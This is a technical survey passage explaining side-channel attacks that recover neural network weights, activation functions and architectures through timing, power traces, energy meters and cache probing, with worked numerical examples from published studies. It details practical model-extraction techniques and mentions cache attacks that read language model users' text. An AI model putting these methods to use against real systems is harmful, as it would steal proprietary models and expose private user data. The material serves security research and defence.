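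Positive weights can't make a positive sum negative. The attacker therefore sets the first input to 200, which lowers the starting sum to 108 − 200 = −92, and looks for crossings from negative to positive. A crossing at 46 means a weight of 2, and one at 23 means a weight of 4. A weight of 0 never produces a crossing. In some neurons, several combinations of weight and bias fit the results, and the attacker has to vary more inputs to determine which is correct.

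Binary weights are even easier to recover because each is 1 or −1, so the program either adds the input or negates it first. Negation takes extra cycles, so the attacker can read all the weights from the durations in a single run. To find the bias, the attacker starts with the inputs that make the sum as low as possible, then raises the sum one unit at a time until the sign flips. In an example with weights of 1 and −1, the sign flipped at inputs of 33 and 0, so the bias was −33.

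Maji and colleagues then attacked a two-layer network that recognizes handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images. They recovered every weight and bias of the floating-point version with an error below 1%, and those of the fixed-point and binary versions exactly. The floating-point result is a functional recovery because the method does not recover the last 16 fraction bits. An attacker who needed those bits would have to use power or electromagnetic measurements.

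### Three processors compared

The researchers also measured an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a RISC-V chip of their own design. Both can multiply two 32-bit integers in one cycle but, like the ATmega328P, have no floating-point unit. The leaks that reveal weights appeared on all three processors, but those that reveal a user's private inputs did not.

| What the attacker times | ATmega328P | Cortex-M0+ | RISC-V chip |
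|---|---|---|---|
| Floating-point multiplication, for weight significands | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| ReLU, for the sign of the sum | leaks | leaks | leaks |
| Conversion of an integer input to floating point, for its exponent | leaks | almost no leak | fixed time |
| Division that rescales the inputs | leaks | leaks | fixed time |

The last row shows the effect of dedicated hardware. The ATmega328P and the Cortex-M0+ divide in software, and on the Cortex-M0+ the time is proportional to the number of 1s in the result. The RISC-V chip has a hardware divider that always takes 32 cycles. Multiplication times also varied less on the Cortex-M0+ than on the ATmega328P, which makes inputs harder to recover from those times.

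All these attacks depend on timing one operation at a time. Maji and colleagues expect this to be very difficult on specialized accelerators, which perform many multiplications in parallel. They suggest that larger tables and carefully chosen inputs might still work there, but did not test this.

### Very small numbers on desktop processors

A hardware floating-point unit can have variable timing too, because many units handle only ordinary numbers at full speed. Subnormal numbers fill the gap between zero and the smallest ordinary number, which is about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ in 32-bit floating point, so that subtracting two different numbers never gives exactly zero. They have an exponent field of 0 and no hidden leading 1 in the significand. Intel's *Operating on Denormals* explains that a software assist usually handles them, which makes arithmetic on them slower.

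In *On Subnormal Floating Point and Abnormal Timing* (2015), Andrysco, Kohlbrenner and colleagues measured how much subnormal numbers slow arithmetic on several Intel and AMD processors. On one Core i7, an ordinary multiplication took 4 cycles and one with a subnormal input took more than 200. Multiplication also slowed when two ordinary numbers had a subnormal product. The researchers used the slowdown to read the pixels of other websites through Firefox.

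Five years later, Gongye, Fei and Wahl applied the effect to neural networks in *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*. On their Intel i7-7700, a multiplication took 10 cycles normally and 124 when the product was subnormal. Suppose a weight is 0.015. Its product with an input becomes subnormal when the input falls below 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ / 0.015, or about 7.8 × 10⁻³⁷. An attacker can find this threshold by repeatedly halving the search range, then use it to calculate the weight's magnitude.

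Gongye and colleagues assumed that the attacker could time only a whole layer. If only one input is nonzero, each neuron in the layer performs just one multiplication with a nonzero input. As the attacker shrinks that input, the layer's time rises by about 114 cycles whenever another neuron's product becomes subnormal. In a layer of 50 neurons, the 50 increases reveal the sizes of 50 weights, but not which neuron each weight belongs to.

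To find which weights belong to the same neuron, the attacker chooses the sizes of two inputs so that their products with two particular weights would almost cancel. If both weights belong to the same neuron, the sum is subnormal and the addition is slow. Reversing the sign of one input shows whether the weights have the same sign. The attacker determines the actual signs and the biases by observing the network's outputs. The attack in *Leaky Nets* doesn't require access to those outputs.

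The target was an MNIST network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 neurons each and 10 outputs, for a total of 42,200 weights. The attack took less than an hour. With a coarse search, the recovered first-layer parameters were off by about 16% on average, but the copy classified 91.9% of test images correctly, compared with 96.0% for the original. A finer search reduced the average error to about 0.2%, and the resulting copy matched the original's accuracy.

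These results depend on inputs as small as 10⁻³⁷, which a device limited to 8-bit pixels would not accept. The network also ran one operation at a time, whereas fast mathematical libraries process many numbers at once.

The slowdown still exists on many processors. *Operating on Denormals* warns of it for Intel's mathematical library, and *Shesha* (2024) describes how the assist on newer Intel processors interrupts work in progress. On AMD's Zen 2 and Zen 3, subnormals slow down multiplication, division and square roots but not addition, according to the *User guide* for Subwoofer, a program that measures such effects. This might disrupt the matching step of the attack, although Subwoofer tests addition with subnormal inputs, while the attack uses ordinary inputs with a subnormal sum. Gongye and colleagues saw a weaker slowdown on an ARM Cortex-A9.

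Many processors let a program replace subnormal numbers with zero. This setting removed the slowdown on every processor that Andrysco and colleagues tested with Intel's SSE instructions, but the older x87 instructions have no such setting. *MammothDP* (2026), a system for training decision trees on private data, still avoids using ordinary floating-point instructions on sensitive numbers.

### Skipped zeros

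Multiplying by zero always gives zero, so some programs and chips skip the multiplication to save time. The total running time then depends on the number of zeros, and an attacker who can time individual multiplications can see where the zeros are. Gongye and colleagues report that Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Floating-Point Multiplication Timing Attack on Deep Neural Network*, recovered input images from microcontrollers using the shorter time that multiplications by zero take. Maji and colleagues recovered recognizable MNIST digits by separating zero pixels from nonzero ones. This works because the background of MNIST images is zero, but it would reveal little about an ordinary photograph.

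Large processors have similar shortcuts. In *FeatureBleed*, Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) found that running times on two kinds of Intel hardware and on Nvidia's A100 graphics processor varied with the number of zeros. Because of ReLU, the number of zeros inside a network depends on its input. By timing a service's replies, they could identify which of ten surgical procedures was in a patient's hidden record, with 70% accuracy on the A100 and 61% on the Intel hardware. This leak exposes the data the network processes, not its weights.

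*THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to weights on AMX, a matrix-multiplication unit in Intel server processors. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took an average of 54,005 cycles when the operands contained no zeros and 38,747 when they were all zeros. *THOR* also confirmed that AMX lacks the floating-point timing leak that Gongye and colleagues exploited.

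The attacker sends the network a random pattern of zero and nonzero inputs, then the same pattern with zeros and nonzeros swapped, and keeps whichever pattern takes longer if the difference is large enough. A nonzero input adds time only where it meets a nonzero weight. Over many rounds, the kept patterns therefore have nonzero inputs more than half the time at positions with nonzero weights, and about half the time at positions with zero weights. The attack classified 60% of 64 weights correctly after 5 minutes and all of them after 50.

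The attack needs neither a probe nor the network's outputs, but it reveals only which weights are zero. Dizani and colleagues tested it on a single-layer network, with the attacker's program running on the same server. The timing difference was clearly measurable only when AMX had been idle between multiplications, so a busy server would leak less.

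## Reading neurons, layers and activation functions from a trace

To recover weights one at a time, an attacker has to know which multiplication belongs to which neuron. On a simple microcontroller, a single trace often shows this. The processor finishes one neuron's multiplications and activation function before starting the next. Because multiplications and activation functions use different instructions, they look different in the trace. Each neuron appears as a row of similar peaks followed by a section with a different shape.

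### Counting neurons

Batina and colleagues tried this on the ATmega328P with three small networks that used the sigmoid function. The first had one hidden layer of 6 neurons, the second had layers of 6 and 5, and the third had layers of 6, 5 and 5. They could count the neurons by eye in the trace of one random input, and could do the same for the third network on the Cortex-M3.

The number of peaks within a neuron is also useful because, in a fully connected layer, it equals the number of outputs of the previous layer. The researchers also recorded a larger network on the Cortex-M3, with hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons. A close-up of one neuron shows 20 multiplications followed by a ReLU, and the full trace contains 50 such patterns. Batina and colleagues label this the third layer, but the numbers fit the fourth, whose 50 neurons each receive 20 inputs.

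Real devices may give less tidy traces. Maji and colleagues warn that other parts of a commercial microcontroller, such as serial ports and data converters, can noticeably affect its power consumption. They suggest combining power and electromagnetic measurements, or searching the trace for shapes recorded in advance.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) describes a defence that shuffles the order of the multiplications to protect the weights. The number of neurons per layer was still visible in the traces, because shuffling doesn't change how many multiplications there are.

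### Identifying the activation function

An attacker who can see where the activation function starts and ends can also time it. Batina and colleagues timed four functions on the ATmega328P, with 2,000 measurements of each and random network inputs between −2 and 2. The times are in microseconds:

| Function | Shortest | Longest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| Tanh | 51.9 | 210.7 | 184.9 |
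| Sigmoid | 152.2 | 222.1 | 189.1 |
| Softmax | 724.4 | 877.2 | 813.7 |

ReLU is fast because it only checks whether a number is negative. Softmax computes an exponential for each output neuron to turn the neurons' sums into probabilities, so its time depends on the number of outputs. The figure of 814 microseconds therefore applies only to the output layer in this test. One measurement is enough to recognize either function.

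Sigmoid and tanh are harder to tell apart because they require almost the same work:

sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

tanh(x) = 2 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ) − 1

Both functions need one exponential and one division, and their running times vary with x. A single reading of 190 microseconds could come from either. The mean times are a poor guide because they differ by only about 4 microseconds and shift with the values that reach the function. The shortest times differ much more. In this test, sigmoid never took less than 152 microseconds, so a reading of 100 would rule it out. The attacker can therefore run many different inputs and look for unusually short times.

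This doesn't work on every chip. On the Cortex-M3, sigmoid and tanh had similar shortest times, while tanh had the higher mean and maximum. A more general method is to plot each function's computation time against its input and compare the patterns. On the ATmega328P, the pattern for tanh was more symmetric around zero than the one for sigmoid. The attacker needs to know the neuron's sum to draw this plot, and therefore has to recover its weights first. An attacker who knows which software library the device uses can measure the library's functions in advance.

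### Finding where a layer ends

A row of neurons doesn't necessarily show where one layer ends and the next begins, because most layers consist of the same two operations. Batina and colleagues saw small features at the layer boundaries of their small networks but had little confidence in them. The boundaries are easier to see when neighbouring layers have neurons of different lengths. *SCA Strikes Back*, a later account of the same work, describes the four layers of the 50-30-20-50 network as clearly distinguishable. But if every layer has as many neurons as the network has inputs, every neuron has the same number of multiplications, so that number doesn't reveal the boundaries.

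The researchers determined which layer a neuron belongs to by finding out which numbers it multiplies. A neuron in the same layer as the previous neuron receives the same inputs, while one in the next layer receives the previous layer's outputs, which the attacker can calculate from the weights and activation function already recovered. The attacker runs correlation power analysis on the new neuron twice, once with each set of numbers, and records the highest absolute correlation each time. The correct set should give the higher correlation.

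Suppose a trace shows three neurons, A, B and C, with two multiplications each and the same activation function. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. B must be in the same layer as A, because a neuron fed by A alone would need only one multiplication. C could be a third neuron in that layer, or an output neuron fed by A and B:

```
One layer of three:       x₁, x₂  →  A, B, C
Hidden layer of two:      x₁, x₂  →  A, B  →  C
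```

The attacker has already found that A has two weights of 1, no bias and a ReLU, so its output is x₁ + x₂ whenever that sum is positive. In reality, C is an output neuron, and its first weight is 3. Its first product is therefore three times A's output. The attacker records six runs:

| x₁ | x₂ | A's output | C's first product | Hamming weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 15 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 2 |
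| 5 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 24 | 2 |
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 33 | 2 |
| 11 | 2 | 13 | 39 | 4 |

The attacker sees neither the products nor the weight, only a signal that rises with the Hamming weight. Assuming that there is no noise and that the weight is a whole number from 1 to 7, the correlations are:

| Candidate weight | If C multiplies x₁ | If C multiplies A's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 4 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
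| 3 or 6 | −0.19 | 1.00 |
| 5 | −0.17 | −0.47 |
| 7 | −0.30 | 0.22 |

Assuming that C multiplies x₁, the strongest correlation for any weight is only 0.30 in absolute value. The correlation reaches 1.00 with A's output, so C belongs to the next layer. The tie between 3 and 6 doesn't affect this conclusion. If C had been a third neuron in the first layer with the same weight, the correlation would have reached 1.00 with x₁ and at most 0.38 with A's output.

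The gap is smaller on a real chip because noise lowers the correct correlation. The wrong assumption can also produce some correlation, because A's output depends on x₁. The test doubles the number of correlation analyses but can reuse the traces recorded for the weights. Those traces must cover both sides of a possible boundary. The 50-30-20-50 network took 9.8 milliseconds to run, too long to record easily in one piece at a useful resolution, so the researchers measured two consecutive layers at a time.

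An error in A's weights would distort the calculated outputs and weaken the test, so the attacker recovers structure and weights together, layer by layer.

### Pooling layers and convolutional networks

Convolutional networks often contain pooling layers, which shrink an image by replacing each small block of values with a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest value, while average pooling takes the mean. For a block containing 3, 8, 5 and 1, max pooling gives 8 and average pooling gives 4.25. Neither has any weights to recover, but the attacker has to know which one the network uses in order to calculate the next layer's inputs.

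Max pooling and average pooling need different instructions. Max pooling compares each value with the largest so far and replaces the stored value if the new one is larger. Average pooling adds the values and then divides. Batina and colleagues say this makes them easy to distinguish, and add that an attacker could just guess max pooling, since most convolutional networks use it. The network they tested had three max pooling layers and no average pooling, so it was a weak test of the method.

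That network ran on the CMSIS-NN library, whose code is public. An attacker can study the code to learn which loops each type of layer runs, then look for those loops in a trace. Joud, Moellic and colleagues developed this approach for the Cortex-M7 in *Like an Open Book?* (2023). They extracted the architectures of fully connected and convolutional networks from an electromagnetic trace, using simple pattern recognition, an analysis of the library and knowledge of how people usually design networks. Some cases remained difficult, but they judged the attack relatively simple compared with extracting weights.

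### Using a processor's own energy meter

Server processors carry out many multiplications at once, and an attacker who rents space on a server can't attach a probe. *DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) instead used the processor's RAPL energy meter, taking separate readings for the processor cores and main memory every millisecond. That rate is far too slow to show individual neurons. A small fully connected layer may last only one or two readings, while a single convolutional layer can fill more than half the trace.

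The attacker's program and the target network ran in separate containers, which are isolated environments that share one operating system. Linux had already stopped ordinary users from reading RAPL because of earlier attacks, but programs inside containers could still read it in the version of Docker the researchers tested. The attacker sent the network one batch of images and recorded the energy used while the network processed it.

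The researchers trained a neural network to label every reading with a type of layer. One part of it, a U-Net, recognizes shapes in the trace, and the other, a BiLSTM, uses the order of the readings. During training, an ordinary score for each reading would have favoured long layers, so the researchers added a score for each layer as a whole:

L = −Σ log Pₘ

Here Pₘ is the average probability the network gives to the correct type across all readings of layer m. A layer with two readings counts as much as one with a thousand. In a test with a smaller training set, removing this score lowered the accuracy of the recovered structures from 96.2% to 83.6%.

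Seven more networks then estimate the details of each layer. Some details have only a few likely values. For example, the researchers assume that a kernel is 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels wide, so choosing between these is a simple classification problem. The number of kernels in a layer can vary much more. To find it, the attack estimates the number of operations in the layer from its part of the trace and uses the formula

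operations = (C × K²) × (N × H × W) × B

where C is the number of input channels (3 for a colour image), K the width of the kernel, N the number of kernels, H and W the height and width of the output, and B the number of images in the batch. The attacker knows or has already estimated everything except N.

Suppose a layer applies 3 × 3 kernels to 128 colour images and its output is 224 × 224. Each kernel then accounts for about 173 million operations. If the estimate for the whole layer is 11 billion operations, the number of kernels, N, is about 63.4. Gao and colleagues round this to the nearest power of two, 64, because the number of kernels in a layer of a popular network is usually a power of two. The rounding corrects large errors, since any estimate between about 46 and 90 gives 64. But it would also change a correct estimate of 96 kernels to 128.

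The researchers generated 11,152 architectures with 2 to 152 layers. Some were variants of the image-recognition networks VGG and ResNet, and others were random combinations of layers. They used 10,000 architectures for training and 1,152 for testing, each with five image sizes, which gave 5,760 test traces.

The accuracy score for a recovered structure is based on how many layers must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct it. A list that omits one of four layers scores 75%. The average score was 99.75%, and almost all the structures were exactly right. Estimates of layer details were judged by F1 score, which penalizes both false and missed identifications. The F1 score was 99.60% overall and 98.93% for the number of kernels alone. Average pooling was the hardest type of layer to locate, with 92.9% of its readings labelled correctly, compared with 99.6% for max pooling. Layers with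 little computation produce fewer readings.

These results depend on training with traces from the same type of processor. When Gao and colleagues applied the trained networks to a different Intel processor, the accuracy of the recovered structures fell to 59.8%. Retraining with traces from 100 architectures on the new processor raised it to 97.6%.

Other programs on the server also reduce accuracy. A web server running with default settings in a third container lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 94.8% on a set of 100 random architectures, and combining three measurements raised it to 96.9%. A program designed to keep the memory very busy lowered accuracy on the main test from 99.75% to 46.7%.

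The method also assumes that the target resembles the training networks. It does not cover the grouped convolutions common in lightweight networks for small devices, and the test set contained no transformers, the type of network behind language models.

Gao and colleagues reported the container problem to Docker in July 2023, and its security team prepared a fix. But restricting access to RAPL does not fully stop the attack, because processors adjust their clock speed according to the power they use, and ordinary Linux users could read that speed on the researchers' machine. When retrained on clock-speed traces, the attack recovered structures with 99.04% accuracy.

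## Recovering matrix sizes from blocked matrix multiplication

Gao and colleagues estimated layer sizes with neural networks trained on thousands of example architectures. An attacker who shares a processor with the target can instead calculate the sizes from how the target's software multiplies matrices, as Yan and colleagues demonstrated in *Cache Telepathy* (preprint 2018, revised version published 2020).

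### Watching code through the cache

A processor's cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data and instructions. A chip's cores usually share the largest level of cache. When a program runs a function, the function's instructions enter this shared cache, and another program can detect that by timing its own memory reads.

Flush+Reload is one of two standard techniques that Yan and colleagues used. The attacker removes one of the function's instructions from the cache, waits, and then times how long it takes to read it again. A fast read means the target has run the function in the meantime. This works only if the attacker and the target use the same physical copy of the library, which happens when the operating system merges identical pages of memory.

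Prime+Probe doesn't need shared memory. Each memory address maps to one small group of cache slots, called a set. The attacker fills the set that the function's instructions use with their own data, waits, and then times reading that data back. A slow read means that another program, probably the target, has pushed some of the data out. Prime+Probe is noisier but more practical, because most cloud providers turn off page merging for security reasons.

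The researchers checked the cache every 2,000 clock cycles. They could tell that the function had run when a read took less than 75 cycles with Flush+Reload, or more than 500 cycles with Prime+Probe.

### From loop counts to dimensions

Large matrices don't fit in the cache, so fast libraries cut them into blocks. To multiply an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix, the open-source library OpenBLAS runs three nested loops, one for each dimension. Inside the loops, one function copies, or "packs", a block of the first matrix into a buffer, a second function does the same for the second matrix, and a third multiplies the two blocks. The block sizes are in the public source code, so an attacker who counts how often the packing functions run can tell roughly how large the matrices are.

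The last blocks supply the rest of the information. A dimension is rarely an exact multiple of the block size, and OpenBLAS divides the remainder equally between the last two blocks. Suppose the block size is 320 and the dimension is 1,024. After two full blocks, 384 rows are left, which the library processes as two blocks of 192. The attacker sees four iterations, the last two of which take 0.6 times as long as a full one, and calculates

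2 × 320 + 2 × 0.6 × 320 = 1,024

In general, with block size P and i iterations,

m = (i − 2) × P + 2 × (t_short / t_full) × P

where t_short and t_full are the times for a short block and a full one. The formula assumes that the time is proportional to the size of the block. The attacker finds k in the same way from the middle loop.

The third dimension, n, is easier to measure. It is the number of columns in the second matrix, which OpenBLAS packs in narrow strips. OpenBLAS multiplies each strip as soon as it is packed, so the attacker can count the strips. In one example trace, the target packed a block of the first matrix, then 11 strips of the second, then two more blocks of the first. Yan and colleagues give a strip width of 24 columns for 64-bit numbers. If the target used that width, the second matrix had between 241 and 264 columns. The error in n was negligible for every layer they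 tested.

The method can't determine m or k exactly when that dimension is no more than twice the block size. With a block size of 320, OpenBLAS would process 500 rows as two blocks of 250. The attacker would have no full block to compare them with and would learn only that the dimension is at most 640.

Yan and colleagues also attacked Intel's closed-source MKL library. They analyzed its machine code and found the same pattern of packing and multiplying. They found the block sizes by enlarging a test matrix until a loop ran one more time. But MKL handles small matrices with a single loop along the largest dimension and no packing. For these matrices, an attacker can estimate the largest dimension but only the product of the other two.

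### From dimensions to layers

The matrix sizes translate into an architecture as follows:

| Feature of the network | How the attacker finds it |
|---|---|
| Number of fully connected layers | number of multiplications |
| Number of convolutional layers | number of multiplications ÷ images in the batch |
| Neurons in a fully connected layer | rows of the weight matrix that receives their outputs |
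| Kernels in a convolutional layer | rows of the kernel matrix |
| Width of a kernel | √(columns of the kernel matrix ÷ kernels in the previous layer) |
| Shrinking of the image between layers | √(output positions of one layer ÷ output positions of the next) |

For example, suppose a layer has 64 kernels and the next layer's kernel matrix has 576 columns. Each kernel in the next layer has 576 weights across 64 channels, or nine per channel, which makes it a 3 × 3 kernel. A 1 × 9 kernel would give a matrix of the same size, but kernels in modern networks are nearly always square.

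Kernel widths have to be whole numbers, which helps when a measurement gives only a range. In one layer of ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues could tell only that each kernel had between 68 and 384 weights. They had measured 118 kernels in the previous layer. The number of weights per kernel must be 118 times a square number, and 118 × 4 is 472, so the kernels had to be 1 × 1. The measured 118 was slightly wrong, and they rounded it to 128 because they assumed that the number of kernels is a multiple of 64.

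The attacker can use the same reasoning to find where the image shrinks. One group of layers in ResNet-50 produced about 3,072 output positions per channel, and the next layer produced between 524 and 1,536. Halving the width and height divides 3,072 by 4, which gives 768 and fits the range. Dividing both by 3 gives a number below the range, so they must have halved. The next layer's true number of positions was 784. However, the attacker can't tell whether a pooling layer halved the width and height or the kernel moved two pixels at a time (a stride of 2).

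Activation functions don't affect the matrix sizes. Yan and colleagues point out that sigmoid and tanh usually call the standard mathematical library and ReLU doesn't, so an attacker could recognize ReLU by watching whether that library's code runs, but couldn't tell sigmoid from tanh this way.

### Finding shortcuts

ResNet-50 also contains shortcuts, which carry the output of one layer past several others and add it to a later output. The addition doesn't involve a matrix multiplication, but it takes time. The delay between two multiplications normally depends on the sizes of the earlier layer's output and the later layer's input. ResNet-50 has four kinds of module, each a group of three or four layers. In the first kind, the delay after the fourth layer was much longer than these sizes would predict, so a shortcut had to end there.

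To find where the connection began, the researchers looked for an earlier output with the same dimensions, since a network can add two outputs only if their sizes match. Only the first layer's output matched. They also inferred from the sizes that the second layer did not receive the first layer's output. For example, a layer with 256 kernels can't feed one whose kernels have 64 weights each, because 64 isn't 256 times a square number. The reconstructed connections matched the real ones. In the third and fourth kinds of module, the matrices were too small for the extra delay to be noticeable.

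### How many candidates remain

The researchers tested the attack on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with the attacker and the target on different cores of a four-core Intel Xeon. Each network ran on a single thread. The table gives the number of architectures that still fitted the measurements:

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | over 5.4 × 10¹² | over 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
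| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The 2018 preprint gives a much larger starting number for VGG-16, over 10³⁵, but the same final number of 16. The starting number is larger because the preprint counts all 13 convolutional layers and the three fully connected ones. Many of these layers are copies of each other, and the published version counts only the five distinct ones. The researchers allowed 32 possible numbers of kernels and 11 kernel widths, which gives 352 options for each convolutional layer. The published starting number is therefore 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹². For ResNet-50, both versions count only the distinct modules, and the starting number barely changed.

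VGG-16 probably still has 16 candidates because pooling and stride can't be told apart. The image shrinks four times between the five distinct layers, and either pooling or stride could explain each reduction, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations.

To find the right candidate, an attacker has to train a network with each architecture and compare the results. Yan and colleagues assumed that each network would take two days to train on a $3-an-hour graphics processor. They estimated the total cost at about $2,000 for VGG-16 and $74,000 for ResNet-50 with OpenBLAS. For ResNet-50 with MKL, it was over $884,000 even with Flush+Reload.

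The preprint reported network results only for Flush+Reload and described Prime+Probe as just as accurate. The published results confirm this for OpenBLAS but not for MKL, where Prime+Probe could not follow the single loop used for small matrices. With Prime+Probe on MKL, ResNet-50 still had 5.7 × 10¹⁵ candidates, or 41,472 without its fourth kind of module. The poor result on MKL is a serious weakness in practice because Prime+Probe, unlike Flush+Reload, still works when a cloud provider turns off page merging.

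The attack doesn't recover any weights, because the loops run the same number of times whatever values the matrices contain. An attacker would need another method to recover the weights, such as correlation power analysis, although Mohammadi and colleagues describe *Cache Telepathy* as also recovering a network's parameters.

### Newer software

The attack also requires the target to use a matrix library that the attacker has studied. Some companies now use compilers such as TVM and Glow, which turn a network into a standalone program with its own matrix code, so the attacker doesn't know which functions to watch. In *DeepCache*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024) concluded that earlier cache attacks don't work on such programs, but found that different layers still leave different repeating patterns in the cache, because the compilers divide the work into blocks and choose the loops to suit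 each layer.

The attacker exploits this by compiling many known layers, recording their patterns and looking for the closest match to the target's pattern. Liu and colleagues collected 372 layers and similar operations from 30 networks, and kept the two target networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, out of the training data. Using Prime+Probe on the shared cache, they identified every layer type and every detail, such as kernel size, in three of four tests. In the fourth, ResNet18 compiled with TVM, they identified 95.2% of the types and 92.6% of the details correctly.

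In *ZKCache*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar leak in software that produces zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that its secret network produced a certain answer without revealing the network. The computer's memory accesses while generating the proof expose the architecture, though the proof itself does not. With one Prime+Probe trace per trial, the researchers identified 98.6% of layer types and 93.2% of layer details in VGG16 and ResNet-18. In 50 of 60 trials on ResNet-18, they recovered the full sequence of layer types and all the connections, including the shortcuts.

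Like Yan and colleagues, they used the fact that the sizes of connected layers have to fit together. Without this and similar checks, they got only 85.8% of the details right. The attack can't exactly match a layer whose settings are missing from its database, though the database covered more than 91% of the layers in every test.

Neither study shows that the original attack works on current matrix libraries. The proof software handles convolutions one small product at a time, without a blocked matrix routine. Both studies used an Intel Core i7-9700K desktop processor.

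Researchers have recently used cache attacks on language models mostly to spy on users. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes an attack that reveals the words a model reads and writes, because the program running the model looks up each word fragment in a table in memory. The attack worked on all ten of the tested programs that run language models on an ordinary processor. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) also reconstructs a model's output from cache traces. Some language models divide their input among subnetworks called "experts", and *MoEcho* (2025) uses the cache to measure how much work each one gets.

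Newer hardware also leaks information through timing. Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *GATEBLEED* that Intel's AMX matrix unit powers down when idle and can take up to 20,000 cycles to power back up. An attacker's program on the same core can use this delay to tell how recently the target used AMX. The researchers used it to identify which expert a model had selected and whether a particular input was in its training data, but not to measure the sizes of its matrices.

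## Combining the leaks to reconstruct a whole network

A cache attack can recover the sizes of a network's layers but not its weights. An attacker with a probe can recover both from the same traces, because each part they recover helps them attack the next. *CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018) describes the complete procedure, and a revised version, *CSI NN*, appeared in 2019.

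Earlier attacks had relied on unusual features of particular designs. Hua and colleagues recovered two well-known image-recognition networks, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, from memory accesses and timing, and recovered the weights by exploiting a feature that removes zeros. But Batina and colleagues point out that they took their measurements with malicious circuitry added to the hardware and also needed the original training data. Wei and colleagues attacked an FPGA and recovered the images it was processing, not the network.

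Batina and colleagues wanted a method that would work on ordinary hardware without training data. They developed it on the ATmega328P, then attacked larger networks on the Cortex-M3. The 2018 version covered only fully connected networks, and a convolutional network was added in 2019.

### The recovery loop

The attack recovers the network one layer at a time. For each layer, the attacker:

1. Recovers a neuron's weights with correlation power analysis, using the layer's known inputs.
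2. Decides whether the neuron belongs to this layer or the next, using the correlation test described earlier.
3. Calculates the neuron's sum for every recorded run.
4. Identifies the activation function by comparing its running times with these sums.
5. Calculates the layer's outputs, which are the known inputs to the next layer.

The attacker can use the same traces for every layer. A trace of a complete run contains every multiplication, each at a different moment, so the attacker only has to calculate new predictions to compare with it. If 1,000 traces are enough to recover any one weight, they are also enough for a network with 100 weights.

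Batina and colleagues had to record their 50-30-20-50 network two layers at a time, so they could reuse traces only within each pair of layers. Each trace contained about 4.6 million readings. They averaged ten runs per trace to reduce noise, so each trace took slightly over a second.

### A network with three neurons

The earlier example of the layer test has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden neurons, A and B, and an output neuron, C. The weights are whole numbers from 1 to 7, and there are no biases or noise. A has weights 1 and 1, and C's first weight is 3. Suppose B has weights 3 and 1, and C's second weight is 2.

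The attacker starts with A. After both multiplications, three pairs of weights fit the signal perfectly: (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4). For B, both (3, 1) and (6, 2) fit. The attacker chooses the smallest pair each time. As in *Leaky Nets*, a wrong scale does no harm because the next layer's weights compensate for it.

The attacker already knows that B is in the same layer as A, and recognizes both activation functions as ReLUs from their short running times. The attacker can now calculate the outputs of A and B for all six runs:

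| x₁ | x₂ | A's output | B's output | C's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 29 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 42 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| 7 | 1 | 8 | 22 | 68 |
| 9 | 2 | 11 | 29 | 91 |
| 11 | 2 | 13 | 35 | 109 |

The attacker doesn't know the last column yet. The layer test has already shown that C's first product is a multiple of A's output, with a weight of 3 or 6. Assuming the weight is 3, the attacker predicts the Hamming weight of 3 × A + c × B for each candidate c. The correct value, 2, gives a correlation of 1.00, compared with 0.85 for the next best candidate, 6, so the attacker now has the whole network.

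An error in the first layer would have spoiled this result. Suppose the attacker had recorded A's second weight as 2 instead of 1. The calculated outputs of A would then be 9, 9, 15, 9, 13 and 15. Multiplying these by C's true first weight, 3, gives 27, 27, 45, 27, 39 and 45, which all have a Hamming weight of 4. The predictions for the correct weight therefore never change, so they have no correlation with C's signal. The candidates 1, 2, 4 and 7 share the highest absolute correlation, 0.56, so the attacker would choose a wrong weight for C even though C's signal was perfect.

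In a fully connected network, every neuron passes its output to every neuron in the next layer, so a single incorrectly recovered weight can affect the recovery of all of them. Joud and colleagues call this the snowball effect.

### Results on trained networks

Batina and colleagues tested the full procedure on three trained networks on the Cortex-M3:

| Network | Task | Original accuracy | Recovered accuracy |
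|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 | Analyzing traces from an encryption device | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| Fully connected, four hidden layers of 200 | Recognizing MNIST digits | 98.16% | 98.15% |
| Convolutional, three convolutional layers, three max pooling layers and one fully connected layer | Recognizing objects in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs | 78.47% | 78.11% |

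The first network is itself a tool for side-channel attacks. It takes 50 readings from a trace and predicts the Hamming weight of a value inside an encryption device. Security laboratories use such networks to test products, so someone who stole one could use it to attack those products.

The average weight error in the MNIST network was about 0.0025. Batina and colleagues tested candidates 0.01 apart in their experiments on single weights. Rounding a number to the nearest 0.01 causes an error of up to 0.005, or 0.0025 on average, so the reported error is what one would expect if the attack found the nearest candidate for almost every weight. If so, the accuracy was nearly unchanged mainly because rounding this network's weights to two decimal places has little effect on it.

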